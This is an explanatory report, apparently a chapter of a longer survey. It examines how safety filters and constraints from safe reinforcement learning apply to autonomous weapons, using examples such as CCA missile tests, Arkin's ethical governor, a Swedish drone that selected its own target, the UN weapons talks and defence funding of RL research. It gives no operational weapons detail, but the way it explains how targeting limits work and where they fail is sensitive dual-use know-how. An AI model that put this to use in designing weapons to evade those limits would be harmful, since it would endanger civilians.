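According to Anduril's account in *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (Trevithick, 2026), the aircraft took off and the company's software received data on the target's position and movement. A human operator then told the aircraft to engage the target, and it fired.

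The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* reports that the test showed these aircraft can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters", but that the decision to fire remains exclusively with a human operator. On that account, a human decided to attack this particular target, and the launch appears to count as semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive.

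None of the official accounts reports that an RL policy flew the aircraft or controlled the launch. Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone* (2026) reports that Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are competing to supply the aircraft's autonomy software. The launch is evidence that an uncrewed jet can fire a missile on command, but it provides no evidence about the performance of learned pilots.

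It is unclear whether the AIM-120 missile fired by the YFQ-44A carried an explosive warhead. An Air Force spokesperson said the missile was inert, according to Stassis (2026) in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*. But D'Urso (2026), in *YFQ-44A CCA Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM for the First Time*, notes that its coloured bands appear to indicate an explosive warhead. The Air Force's chief of staff said the missile "was tracking the target" but withheld further details for security reasons.

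Turkey and Australia had already fired missiles from similar aircraft in December 2025. In the Australian test, a Boeing MQ-28 destroyed a real target drone after receiving authorisation from a crewed E-7A aircraft, according to ASDNews' *Boeing, RAAF Achieve CCA Missile Fire from MQ-28 Ghost Bat* (2025). The second American type, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, fired an AIM-120 in November 2026, according to D'Urso's *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (2026). Stassis's *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (2026) reports that this target was also digital.

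The Air Force hasn't published the "pilot-defined parameters" for the July launch. If they specified one target, the software had little to decide beyond how and when to fire. If a future pilot instead set an area and a type of aircraft to attack, the software would be choosing the targets. The Air Force's promise of human control would rule that out as a matter of policy, but the public accounts don't show what in the software, if anything, enforces it.

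## Using constraints to limit the use of force

Most of the limits described so far protect a vehicle, its crew or its mission. A safety filter could also protect other people by restricting a weapon to a set area, time window or class of targets, or by requiring human approval. This is the strongest humanitarian argument for using safety methods in weapons, and roboticists were making it years before RL researchers adopted shields.

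### The ethical governor

In 2007, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed an "ethical governor" for armed robots in work funded by the US Army. The name refers to the governor on a steam engine, which reduces the steam when the engine runs too fast. The robot's ordinary software would propose an attack, and the governor would check the proposal before the robot could fire.

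The governor applies prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and obligations from the mission's orders. It permits lethal force only if the attack breaks no prohibition and at least one obligation requires it. It then compares the available weapons and aiming points by the damage they would probably do to civilians and their property, and blocks the attack if no option is acceptable.

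One of Arkin's simulations drew on a 2006 incident in Afghanistan, when US forces watched a large group of Taliban fighters at a cemetery and held their fire. In the simulation, the governor blocked the attack because cemeteries were on its list of protected places.

Arkin argued that robots might eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. Soldiers sometimes kill civilians out of fear, anger or revenge. Arkin cited a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can wait until a target's identity is clearer. A working governor would also apply the same rules in every engagement, whether or not anyone investigated it.

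Like a shield, the governor checks actions that another controller proposes, which could be an RL policy. A shield looks ahead, but the governor mainly judges one proposed attack at a time. That is enough while the system can still hold fire. Once a missile is in flight, it has to come down somewhere, so a constraint on it must look ahead as a shield does.

### Boundaries and deadlines

A filter can enforce limits on place and time. For example, it could allow a crop-spraying drone to spray only one field and require it to be home by 8 a.m.

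The boundary works like the wall in the warehouse example, but it applies to where the spray lands. If droplets take 3 seconds to fall and the wind blows at 4 m/s, they drift 12 m, so the filter has to close the valve 12 m before the downwind edge. Weapons have the same problem, because a drone inside its permitted area can still injure people outside it.

The deadline is less straightforward, because if h is simply the time left, it falls by one second every second whatever the drone does, and no steering can satisfy the barrier condition for long. Defining h as the time left minus the time needed to fly home at full speed works better. Flying straight home at that speed then keeps h constant, hovering lowers it by one second every second, and flying directly away at that speed lowers it by two.

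With α = 0.1 s⁻¹, the filter allows h to fall by up to 3 seconds per second when h is 30 seconds, so the drone may go anywhere. When h is 10 seconds, it may fall by only 1 second per second, so the drone may hover but not fly further away. When h reaches zero, the drone must head home.

Limits on area and time are good candidates for enforcement because vehicles already measure their position and carry a clock. These limits can also settle cases where the target is hard to define. In Just Security's example of tanks that scatter before a swarm of drones arrives, a tight boundary and a deadline would end the hunt without anyone deciding whether a lone tank still belonged to the formation.

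The filter depends on an accurate position estimate, though. If jamming or false satellite signals put that estimate off by 500 m, the filter will enforce the boundary in the wrong place.

### A drone that chose its own target

Amir (2026) reported in September, in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, that a Swedish drone had selected and bombed a target while relying on a "human-drawn map". According to InternetUA's Ukrainian summary of the article, *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026), the test took place in January on a snow-covered range. The drone detected several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, flew to it and dropped an explosive. People had defined the mission, set its parameters and pressed the start button. A pilot stood by with a continuous link to the drone but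 never intervened.

BAE Systems made the drone, and the software came from Scaleout, a spin-off that had joined a NATO programme, according to Uppsala University's *Uppsala innovation in cyber security to help NATO* (2025). Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) is the company's account of a strike demonstration that winter. It describes no RL, and it names a different drone and different targets, so it may concern another flight.

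The software chose the target, even with the map. It is less clear whether the map confined the drone. A map can mark a boundary that a filter enforces, or it can show a drone where to search, which wouldn't prevent an attack elsewhere. InternetUA mentions the parameters that people set but no map. Scaleout doesn't mention a map, a time limit or a check for civilians in its account. Even a strictly enforced boundary would permit attacks on both army trucks and ambulances inside it.

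Scaleout's software scores the objects it detects by "mission-configurable criteria" and can switch to a higher-scoring one during the flight without asking an operator. This ranking isn't a limit either, because a score, like a reward, only identifies the best available option. If the only object in view is a bus that the software has mistaken for a command vehicle, the bus ranks first. The software needs a separate constraint to rule out every object in view, such as a list of forbidden targets or a minimum level of certainty, though a misidentified object could still meet that minimum.

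The standby pilot was a real safeguard in the January test, but Scaleout promotes its system for places where drones have no connection. There, the pilot could not stop an attack, but a boundary stored on board would still work, which is a good reason to want one. Without the pilot, the drone would have fewer limits in war than it had on the test range.

### Civilians and proportionality

Limiting attacks to a class of target, such as tanks, is less simple than setting a boundary because the filter checks a label supplied by image-recognition software. If the software mislabels another object as a tank, the filter won't block the attack.

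Suppose the farm drone is allowed to spray only weeds, and its software correctly identifies 99 per cent of weeds and 99 per cent of crop plants. In a field with 100 weeds and 10,000 crop plants, it sprays 99 weeds and 100 crop plants. Just over half the plants it sprays are crops, yet the filter records no violations because the software labelled them all as weeds. The same arithmetic applies wherever civilians greatly outnumber fighters.

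The law also protects people according to what they are doing. A soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight is no longer a lawful target. A civilian who joins the fighting loses protection while taking part. Software would have to recognize these changes from a distance, even when people may have good reasons to hide.

Arkin's defenders can rightly reply that soldiers misidentify people too, so the fair comparison is with soldiers, not perfection. That comparison requires evidence from realistic conditions, but Arkin's prototype largely took the identity of its targets as given and left recognizing them to better sensors.

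Proportionality is even harder to express as a constraint. The laws of war forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". A filter with a reliable estimate of expected civilian deaths could easily enforce a cap of two, for example, but the legal test has no fixed cap. Two deaths might be excessive for destroying a parked truck but not for stopping an attack on a town, and the value of destroying the truck depends on the rest of the campaign.

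Numerical thresholds can still be useful for determining who must judge a strike, though they don't replace that judgement. The US military has used thresholds for expected civilian deaths above which a strike needed approval from a more senior commander. A filter could apply the same rule by blocking such a strike until that commander approves it.

A filter that requires human approval can confirm that someone pressed a button, but not that they had the time and information to decide. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* that people often defer to flawed AI recommendations, especially under time pressure or when it is unclear whether they have the authority to intervene.

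| Limit | What the filter has to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Position, and how far the effects reach | Jamming, and harm beyond the boundary |
| Time | The clock, and the time needed to stop or leave | Wrong estimates of that time |
| Class of target | A label from recognition software | Wrong labels that look like compliance |
| Proportionality | Expected harm and military advantage | No agreed way to compare them |
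| Human approval | Whether someone approved | Approval without real judgement |

### Who can remove the limit

All these limits are settings in software that the weapon's owner controls, and such settings are easy to change. DJI, for example, long blocked its civil drones from flying in certain restricted areas, such as those around airports. In January 2025 the company turned its American no-fly zones into warnings that a pilot can dismiss.

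Military owners have stronger reasons to loosen a limit, for example when the enemy learns where the boundary is and stays just outside it. Scaleout presents adjustability as an advantage, describing a system that armed forces can use at different levels of autonomy depending on the mission and the rules of engagement. Updates can also change a limit's effect without changing the filter. Scaleout's platform can send new recognition models to whole swarms, and if a new model labels more objects as military vehicles, the drones may attack more objects under the same rule.

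Arkin's design let operators override the governor if they explicitly accepted responsibility. Allowing overrides is sensible if the governor may be wrong. A record of overrides could help investigators afterwards, although the armed forces would keep that record.

Coded locks on American nuclear weapons stop a crew from using a weapon without authority, but they don't restrain the president. A filter on a drone could likewise stop an operator from exceeding orders, which would prevent some war crimes. But it wouldn't protect civilians from a government that orders unlawful attacks, because that government also chooses the filter's settings.

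### The UN talks

Diplomats have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2023 the treaty's expert group agreed that states should, when necessary, limit the types of targets these weapons can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of their operation. These limits are close to a list of what a filter could check, but they aren't binding and don't include figures.

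The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has wanted binding rules of this kind since 2021. It also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't adequately predict.

In November 2026, the CCW's members met in Geneva for a review conference. Travers (2026) had written beforehand, in *Regulating 'Killer Robots'*, that what they would discuss there could form the basis of a future agreement. During the meeting, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) urged states to act immediately to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force".

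The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The CCW has 128 members and decides by consensus, so opposition from a few major powers, including the United States and Russia, was enough to block the mandate. Members instead gave the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an agreement, and put off deciding whether it will be binding. Rules on areas, times and targets are therefore still to be written.

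The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Most participating governments held that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference, defended the compromise as a "significant step forward". The ICRC said it regretted the outcome, and Stop Killer Robots complained that the mandate would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people.

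A binding treaty would make it unlawful to remove a limit, which no filter can do by itself. Compliance would be difficult to check, however, because two identical drones can have different limits, and an owner can change the settings after an inspector leaves. Inspectors would probably need mission records that armed forces don't like to share.

### A definition based on behaviour

Negotiators have also struggled to define autonomous weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues, most of whom work at Harvard and one at the US Army War College, object that existing definitions are too broad or too narrow. Critics say the American definition is broad enough to include naval mines and heat-seeking missiles. Another influential definition requires a system to expand its own abilities beyond human expectations, which would exclude most weapons now in use.

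One proposal would add extra oversight for any military system that meets two criteria. First, the system needs machine learning to function, and this brings typical AI risks, such as misidentifying targets, escalating unpredictably or performing worse in unfamiliar places. Second, at least one capability that depends on machine learning has some autonomy in deciding on lethal force or advising on it. Such a system would need the extra oversight even if a human supervises it.

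The table applies the criteria to four systems.

| System | Needs machine learning, with its typical risks | Learning helps decide or advise on lethal force | Extra oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaleout's target-selecting drone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CONCORD, the strike planner | Yes | Yes, as advice | Yes |
| Gaudet's learned interceptor controller | Yes | No, it carries out steering commands | Probably not |
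| Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the 1980s that homes in on radar | No | No | No |

The third row matters most for safe RL. A learned controller can make an interceptor much more likely to hit and still fall outside the definition, because the controller does not help choose the target. This exclusion seems reasonable if the definition is meant to govern decisions to kill, but it leaves most research on learned guidance and flight control to ordinary weapons testing.

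Another problem is that the first criterion excludes the Harpy, a weapon that selects its own targets, simply because of how its software works. The Harpy finds and attacks radars whose positions were unknown at launch. Simmons-Edler and colleagues reply that older weapons of this kind use simple tracking functions, behave predictably and already come under earlier rules. Their point about predictability is fair, but even a predictable weapon endangers people near the radar. The word "necessary" may also create a loophole, since a manufacturer could add a crude backup mode and argue that the weapon can function without machine learning.

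Defenders of current policy say the Pentagon's weapons approval rules already cover AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues answer that those rules don't define how large a software update must be before it requires new checks, or how often a system that keeps learning needs re-testing. This gap affects any filter that relies on recognition software.

Humanitarian groups prefer bans or strict human control to another category of oversight. The paper responds that nobody has defined "meaningful" control in measurable terms, particularly for fast engagements or large swarms. It proposes testing how systems perform in unfamiliar conditions, documenting their failures and monitoring them after deployment. The two positions still overlap, because the paper also proposes banning AI from making nuclear launch decisions, even under human oversight, and from giving orders to soldiers on the battlefield.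 Those bans are based on the AI's role, so enforcing them wouldn't require a machine to recognize a civilian.

The weakest part of the proposal is enforcement. Simmons-Edler and colleagues want a voluntary consortium of states to set the standards, with each government testing its own weapons. They argue this could adapt faster than a treaty and wouldn't force anyone to reveal sensitive details. It would also avoid the consensus rule that blocked a treaty mandate in Geneva. But a government could stay out, or join and approve its own weapons too easily, and other members would have little way to find out.

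## Who funds and carries out the research

The governments that would test learned weapons also paid for some of the research behind them. The US Air Force was funding RL almost fifty years ago, and American defence agencies helped pay for the 2017 paper that introduced shields to RL. Some safe RL did begin as civil research that armed forces took up later, which is how people often picture the whole field.

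Methods reach weapons research by at least three routes. A defence agency may fund a method from the start, weapons researchers may adopt a method from civil work, or the same people may work in both settings. Evidence of these routes appears in papers' acknowledgements, reference lists and author affiliations.

### Pursuit games at RAND

In the early 1950s the American mathematician Rufus Isaacs studied games in which one player chases another and both move continuously. He worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that began as an Air Force project, from 1948 until the winter of 1954–55, according to *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games*. His paper *The Problem of Aiming and Evasion* begins with "one of the most classic of military problems", which is how to aim at a target that is manoeuvring to confuse you.

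The mathematics was never only military, though. Isaacs used the same theory to plan steel production in a 1953 RAND paper, according to a list of his publications from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. He published the theory only in internal RAND papers until 1965. By 1975 it had been applied to missile guidance in a thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *Differential Game Guidance Versus Proportional Navigation for an Air-to-Air Missile* (Poulter, 1975), which compared the two approaches.

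Civil roboticists have since used an equation named after Isaacs to calculate the states from which a drone can stay safe whatever the wind does. Here a military method became a civil safety method, though the transfer is usually described as going from civil to military use.

### The Air Force and the revival of RL

In *Rediscovering Reinforcement Learning* (Communications of the ACM), Andrew Barto traces RL to theories of animal learning, a "pleasure-pain" system that Alan Turing proposed in 1948, and Arthur Samuel's program that learned to play checkers. Most AI researchers later turned to other methods.

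Harry Klopf, a scientist at the Air Force's avionics laboratory in Ohio, helped bring RL back. He argued that living things, and even single neurons, try to maximize something like pleasure, whereas many biologists thought that living things mainly try to keep their internal condition stable. In 1977 the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR) began paying a group at the University of Massachusetts to find out whether Klopf's theory had merit. Barto joined as a researcher and Richard Sutton as a graduate student. Parts of the theory failed, but Barto and Sutton kept the idea of a learner that maximizes reward without being shown the right answer. They won the 2024 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for developing that idea.

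In the project's final report, *Goal Seeking Components for Adaptive Intelligence*, Barto and Sutton (1981) thanked Klopf for the ideas behind the work. The report lists Klopf as the Air Force's project engineer. Its foreword names image understanding, speech recognition and decision making as abilities the research might lead to, but doesn't mention weapons.

Barto describes the research as "purely curiosity-driven" and recalls that the group owed the Air Force only reports. People who took military money may have reasons to remember it that way, but the 1981 report supports his account. Its foreword describes much of the work as exploratory, and the Air Force released the report to the public without restrictions. The Air Force may still have had practical hopes, since an avionics (aircraft electronics) laboratory would have had obvious uses for a machine that could understand images.

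Air Force support continued for years. Anderson's (1986) doctoral thesis, which combined RL with multilayer neural networks, acknowledges three successive Air Force contracts. Its method was an early form of the one behind most of the learned controllers flying today. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) notes in *AI pioneers Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton win 2024 Turing Award* that it also funded Barto's research. A conference paper by Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991), which presented RL as a form of optimal control, credits Barto's NSF and AFOSR grants in the same sentence. Because RL research in that period had both kinds of funding, calling it either civil or military would be misleading.

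### A missile and a plane

Klopf's own laboratory then applied RL to a pursuit game like the ones Isaacs had studied. In *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game* (1994), Harmon, Baird and Klopf trained software to control both a missile and the plane it was chasing in a simplified two-dimensional simulation. Mathematicians can calculate the best strategies for this game exactly, and the software's strategies came very close to them. In some situations the plane learned to turn towards the missile, as pilots sometimes do. This brought the two closer at first but put more distance between them later.

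AFOSR paid for the missile game under task 2312R1, the same task number that appears on Barto and Sutton's report on the Massachusetts project from 13 years earlier. The Air Force therefore paid for both from the same budget line, but that doesn't show that anyone planned the Massachusetts project as a step towards the missile game.

The paper is clear evidence that a defence laboratory was applying RL to a missile problem more than 30 years ago, but much weaker evidence that the laboratory was trying to build a better missile. Most of the paper compares algorithms, and a game with a known answer is a good way to check a new one. In the journal version, *Reinforcement Learning Applied to a Differential Game* (1995), Harmon, Baird and Klopf called the missile and plane a "test bed" and said the approach applied equally well elsewhere. The game also had no hard limits of the kind that safe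 RL adds.

Even this paper drew on civil research. The algorithm came from an Air Force report, *Advantage Updating* (Baird, 1993), but the tests compared it mainly with Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins had developed in his doctoral thesis at Cambridge. The paper also cites a backgammon program from IBM.

### The Safe Autonomy team and Assured Autonomy

Klopf's laboratory became part of the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) in 1997. Kerianne Hobbs, who has led AFRL's Safe Autonomy team, co-wrote the survey of run-time assurance, the Have Leash hazard analysis and the study of 880 policies trained with and without filters. Hobbs's office address was 2241 Avionics Circle, a few doors from 2185 Avionics Circle, where Klopf worked on the missile game.

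Much of the team's published research concerns spacecraft. McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering*, designed a filter for a small satellite that inspects another satellite. The filter has to simultaneously keep the satellite's battery charged, its temperature down and, when needed, its antenna pointed at the ground station. The paper presents inspection as a step towards repairing satellites and clearing debris. An air force could also use this ability to examine another country's satellites, though the paper doesn't discuss that use.

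The team works closely with universities and companies, and people move between them. Nathaniel Hamilton was at Vanderbilt University at the time of the 880-policy study and by 2024 had moved to Parallax Advanced Research, a non-profit near the air base. In *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) used RL to decide when a backup controller should take over. Two of the seven authors worked at AFRL, and the others at the University of Illinois and a small company. Hobbs and others at the laboratory have published a set of aerospace test problems for safe RL, so tools pass from defence research to civil researchers as well as the other way.

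DARPA announced its Assured Autonomy programme in 2017 to develop ways to keep checking that a vehicle is safe when some of its parts learn. One test problem was using a camera to keep a taxiing aircraft on the centre line, which would be just as useful to an airline.

Many acknowledgements give only a grant number, so it is often hard to tell which papers a programme like this paid for. The original shielding paper, for example, credits a DARPA grant without naming a programme. The "16" in the grant number indicates the 2016 budget year, so the money probably came from something older than Assured Autonomy.

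### Who paid for the first shield

Alshiekh and colleagues tested their shields on a robot in a grid, a simulated car, a submarine video game and the water tank. Two of the six authors, both at the University of Texas, had support from AFRL, DARPA and the Army Research Office, though nothing in the experiments suggests a military sponsor. One of the two, Ufuk Topcu, also had NSF funding and later wrote a paper with Hobbs on safety filters for groups of spacecraft. The Austrian Science Fund supported two authors in Graz, and a German programme for universities supported one in Bremen.

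The table compares this paper with three others.

| Paper | Where the authors worked | Funders named | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alshiekh and colleagues | Universities in the US, Austria and Germany | Three US defence agencies, the NSF, Austrian and German civil funders | Grid worlds, a car, a video game, a water tank |
| Hamilton and colleagues | Vanderbilt, Parallax, AFRL | US Department of Defense, AFRL, a research centre run by Wright State University | A pendulum and spacecraft docking |
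| Autenrieb and colleagues | DLR and MIT | Boeing and AFRL, for one MIT author | A hypersonic glide vehicle |
| Yan and colleagues | Chinese air force and naval universities | Two civil science foundations | Evading an interceptor |

The first row lists civil employers and military funders, while the last lists military employers and civil funders. A reader who looked only at funders would therefore class a paper about a water tank as partly military and a paper on missile evasion as civil research.

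This makes it difficult to estimate how much of safe RL depends on defence money. Miller and colleagues mention more than 200 papers on run-time assurance since 2020, but don't sort them by funder. Sorting them would require a rule for what counts as defence-funded. If a single military grant is enough, the shielding paper counts as one defence-funded paper. Its defence share is two out of six (33 per cent) if counted by authors, and four out of eight (50 per cent) if counted by awards. None of these figures measures the share of the money, because the acknowledgements don't give amounts.

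### China, Europe and Turkey

The Chinese study of missile evasion is an example of the second route, from civil work to weapons. When Yan and colleagues introduce constrained RL, they cite three earlier papers, on drones that serve networks of connected devices, teams of robots, and safe decisions for groups of drones. The third came partly from their own group. Their algorithm is a constrained version of PPO, which researchers at OpenAI published in 2017. The strike planner CONCORD also builds on PPO, and Hamilton and colleagues used PPO for spacecraft docking. A general-purpose algorithm from a civil company therefore underlies work at a Chinese air force university, an American air force laboratory and a project on planning air strikes. Yan and colleagues also cite Gaudet's earlier American research on guiding interceptors.

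The European evidence is more ambiguous. In the hypersonic glide vehicle paper, the footnote about Boeing and AFRL covers only Peter Fisher, one of the two authors at MIT, and not Johannes Autenrieb, who works at DLR. DLR receives money from both civil ministries and the defence ministry, so Autenrieb's employer doesn't show whether defence money funded his work. The safest conclusion is that American defence money supported part of a transatlantic project.

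There is less evidence about who, if anyone, funds safe RL in Turkey. The country launched a missile from an uncrewed jet in late 2025, but that isn't evidence of funding for safe RL.

### How to read a grant or a citation

A grant shows that an agency supported someone during the work, but not why it paid or whether it influenced the results. A Department of Defense fellowship partly supported the 880-policy study, but it pays for a student's doctorate, not a particular product. Some military funding also never appears as a grant. For example, the armed forces pay the salaries of researchers at an air force university, whether or not their papers acknowledge it.

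Missing acknowledgements are a bigger problem. Gaudet's paper on interceptors and the CONCORD paper on strike planning name no funder, and Yan and colleagues name only civil funders. These three papers are among those most plainly about weapons, yet none acknowledges defence funding, while the papers about water tanks and pendulums acknowledge it. A count based on acknowledgements could easily miss the most important research.

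Citations need to be read with similar care. Yan and colleagues built their method on PPO, so their citation of it shows real use. Hamilton and colleagues cite the shielding paper as one approach to safe exploration but study a different one. Miller and colleagues also cite it, but argue that shields need a model of the vehicle and can take a lot of computing to build. A simple count would treat all three citations as evidence that a method had spread. It would also miss any classified programmes that use these methods, because those programmes publish no reference lists.

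## What researchers publish and what they hold back

Even unclassified research can be cut or withheld before outsiders read it. The author may leave out details, the funder may have a right to review the text, and the employer may need to approve it. A conference can then reject the paper, or an online repository can refuse to host it, but these later rejections rarely keep anything secret because the paper can be published elsewhere.

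### Authors, employers and repositories

Authors have the most control because they can decide before anyone else has a copy. Boulanin and colleagues list several options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Authors can omit the riskiest details, release a less capable version, consult their university's ethics staff, or check that their collaborators won't pass on sensitive parts. Researchers who showed that drug-discovery software could design toxic molecules, for example, published the general logic of their experiment but not the full details.

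Between 2023 and 2025, Boulanin and colleagues discussed these choices with students and professors from around the world. Doctoral students found it hard to imagine how theoretical work might do harm. Harm is easier to foresee in applied work, such as an algorithm that controls a swarm of drones. Once its author posts it on GitHub, a site for sharing code, armed forces and criminals can download it too. But according to the professors, universities give researchers little reason to think about misuse. Careers depend on publishing, and promotion committees don't reward researchers for assessing it. These are impressions from workshops, not survey results, though such incentives are familiar in most fields.

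Companies often keep researchers' code secret to protect their business, while many universities refuse contracts that would let a sponsor block publication.

Repositories do the least checking. Many researchers in this field post their papers on arXiv, where volunteer moderators check that a submission is scholarly and in the right subject area, but not whether it could help someone build a weapon. Authors can withdraw a paper later, but arXiv keeps the earlier versions online. Code is just as hard to take back once other people have copied it.

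### Release review and controlled information

Scientists who work for the US Department of Defense need clearance before they publish work related to their jobs. Reviewers look for classified information, technical details that could help an adversary, and conflicts with official policy. They can approve the text, approve it subject to changes, or reject it.

A university team's freedom to publish work done under a defence contract depends on the contract's terms. A standard clause requires the team to get the contracting officer's approval before releasing unclassified information about the work. The clause exempts projects that the department has agreed in writing to treat as fundamental research, meaning basic or applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the government should leave such research unrestricted as far as possible,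 and classify it if national security requires secrecy.

Defence technical reports also carry a letter that determines who may read them. Anyone may read a report marked A. The letters B to F limit a report to particular readers, such as government agencies and their contractors.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is information that isn't classified but that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires agencies to protect. President Obama created the category in 2010 to replace a confusing collection of labels such as "For Official Use Only". It ranges from tax records to technical data with military uses. Readers don't need a security clearance, but they need a lawful government purpose and must store the material on protected systems. One controlled passage is enough to label a whole document CUI, so readers can tell little from the label about how much of the document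 is sensitive.

The 1985 directive treated classification as the way to restrict fundamental research, but CUI rules restrict information that is unclassified. A university and its sponsor try to agree before a project starts on whether it counts as fundamental research. A project can also have an open part and a controlled part.

### An open paper and a controlled report

Anyone can download Gaudet's 2026 paper comparing learned and standard controllers for interceptors. The paper cites a final report from the same year, *Deep Learning Framework for Rapid Development of High Performance Hypersonic Weapons*, which Roberto Furfaro and Gaudet wrote for the University Consortium for Applied Hypersonics, funded by the Department of Defense. According to the reference, the report is controlled unclassified information (CUI), and readers must contact the consortium for access. The Defense Technical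 Information Center, the Pentagon's technical library, will also hold the report, but the library has restricted reports as well as public ones, so the public may still be unable to read it.

Engineers already have ways to make a conventional controller adapt during flight, and adding one to the standard controller might have narrowed the learned controller's lead. Gaudet left this out of the open paper because earlier work, described in the controlled report, found it ineffective in this kind of engagement. The paper also gives reasons from published research, but readers without access to the report can't check that finding.

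The open paper contains nothing else about the report's findings, so the two documents could overlap a great deal or very little. The reference lists a contract number, but the open paper names no funder, so it is unclear whether the same contract paid for it. The paper doesn't mention a release review. It may have gone through one, or the work may have counted as fundamental research.

### Conference rules on weapons

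NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, refuses research whose "primary goal is to increase the lethality of weapons systems", according to the code of ethics in its 2026 handbook for main-track papers. The conference also asks authors to consider whether anyone could foreseeably use their technology to injure or kill people, either directly or through side effects or misuse.

The weapons rule depends on a paper's primary goal, which authors usually state themselves. A better interceptor destroys more missiles, which its designers would probably call defence. A filter that keeps a missile within its structural limits sounds like safety research, though it can also help the missile hit its target. A paper on either subject could plausibly pass. The rule would more clearly exclude a paper whose goal was to make a weapon kill more people, but few authors would describe their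 work that way.

Enforcement is mild. Ethics reviewers advise the programme committee and suggest ways to reduce risks. NeurIPS (2026) describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive, and says the committee may reject papers only in rare cases of gross violation. In past cases, it gave authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit.

ICML, another large machine-learning conference, adapted its guidelines from the NeurIPS code. ICML's *Research Ethics* requires authors to make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their work, discuss them and explain their decisions. It also strongly encourages them to propose ways to reduce those risks. A weapons paper could meet these requirements by discussing its dangers openly.

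These rules also cover only part of the research. Much of the work on learned missile control that Gaudet cites appeared at aerospace conferences, in engineering journals or on arXiv. A ban at NeurIPS would have some value, mainly in showing what machine-learning researchers are willing to be associated with. But the organisers of the AI for Peace workshop at ICLR, a third conference, complain that the main machine-learning conferences have no formal space for researchers to discuss the weaponisation of their work.

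A conference can also exclude papers because of who wrote them. In March 2026, NeurIPS announced that it would bar submissions from organisations on a US sanctions list, which affected several Chinese technology companies. Senior researchers resigned and Chinese academics called for a boycott, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026). NeurIPS later apologised and lifted the bar for papers, according to *NeurIPS 2026 Sanctions Policy Reversal & CFP*, from the news aggregator AI Research Frontier. The bar applied regardless of a paper's subject, so an unlisted company could still have submitted a missile paper.

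### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, a program that wrote text, because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. Critics replied with an argument from computer security, where researchers routinely publish software flaws so that others can fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* whether that argument works in other fields.

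Publishing flaws works for software because programmers can often fix them within weeks and send the fix to every user over the internet. It works less well for locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys. The case for publishing is even weaker in nuclear engineering, because the design of a machine for enriching uranium doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

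Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether attackers would have obtained the published knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. They ask the same questions about defenders, and also whether a good defence exists, how many people would work on it and how expensive it would be to spread. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security. Many AI misuses exploit ordinary habits that a software update cannot fix, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone.

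Publication makes the most difference to people who can apply an idea but couldn't have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone", and who falls in it depends on what researchers release. Suppose 100 groups want a shield for a delivery drone. Twenty could invent the method themselves, another 30 could build it from a paper, and 30 more could use it only with finished code. Publishing the paper then helps 30 groups, and adding the code helps 30 more. Releasing a trained controller mostly helps groups that can't afford the training.

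Military researchers can also build on published work. Yan and colleagues, at Chinese air force and naval universities, based their evasion method on an algorithm that OpenAI had published, although a large military might eventually have developed something similar on its own.

The framework is harder to apply to weapons than to fake news, because a state can be both attacker and defender. A better interceptor can protect a city from missiles, but it can also protect an invading army. Shevlane and Dafoe also leave out wider effects such as military instability, and benefits of openness such as economic growth and public oversight of science. Because of those benefits, publication may be worthwhile even if it increases misuse on balance.

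They reject the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing, because if every researcher reasoned that way, nobody would hold anything back. They suggest asking instead what the whole field should decide.

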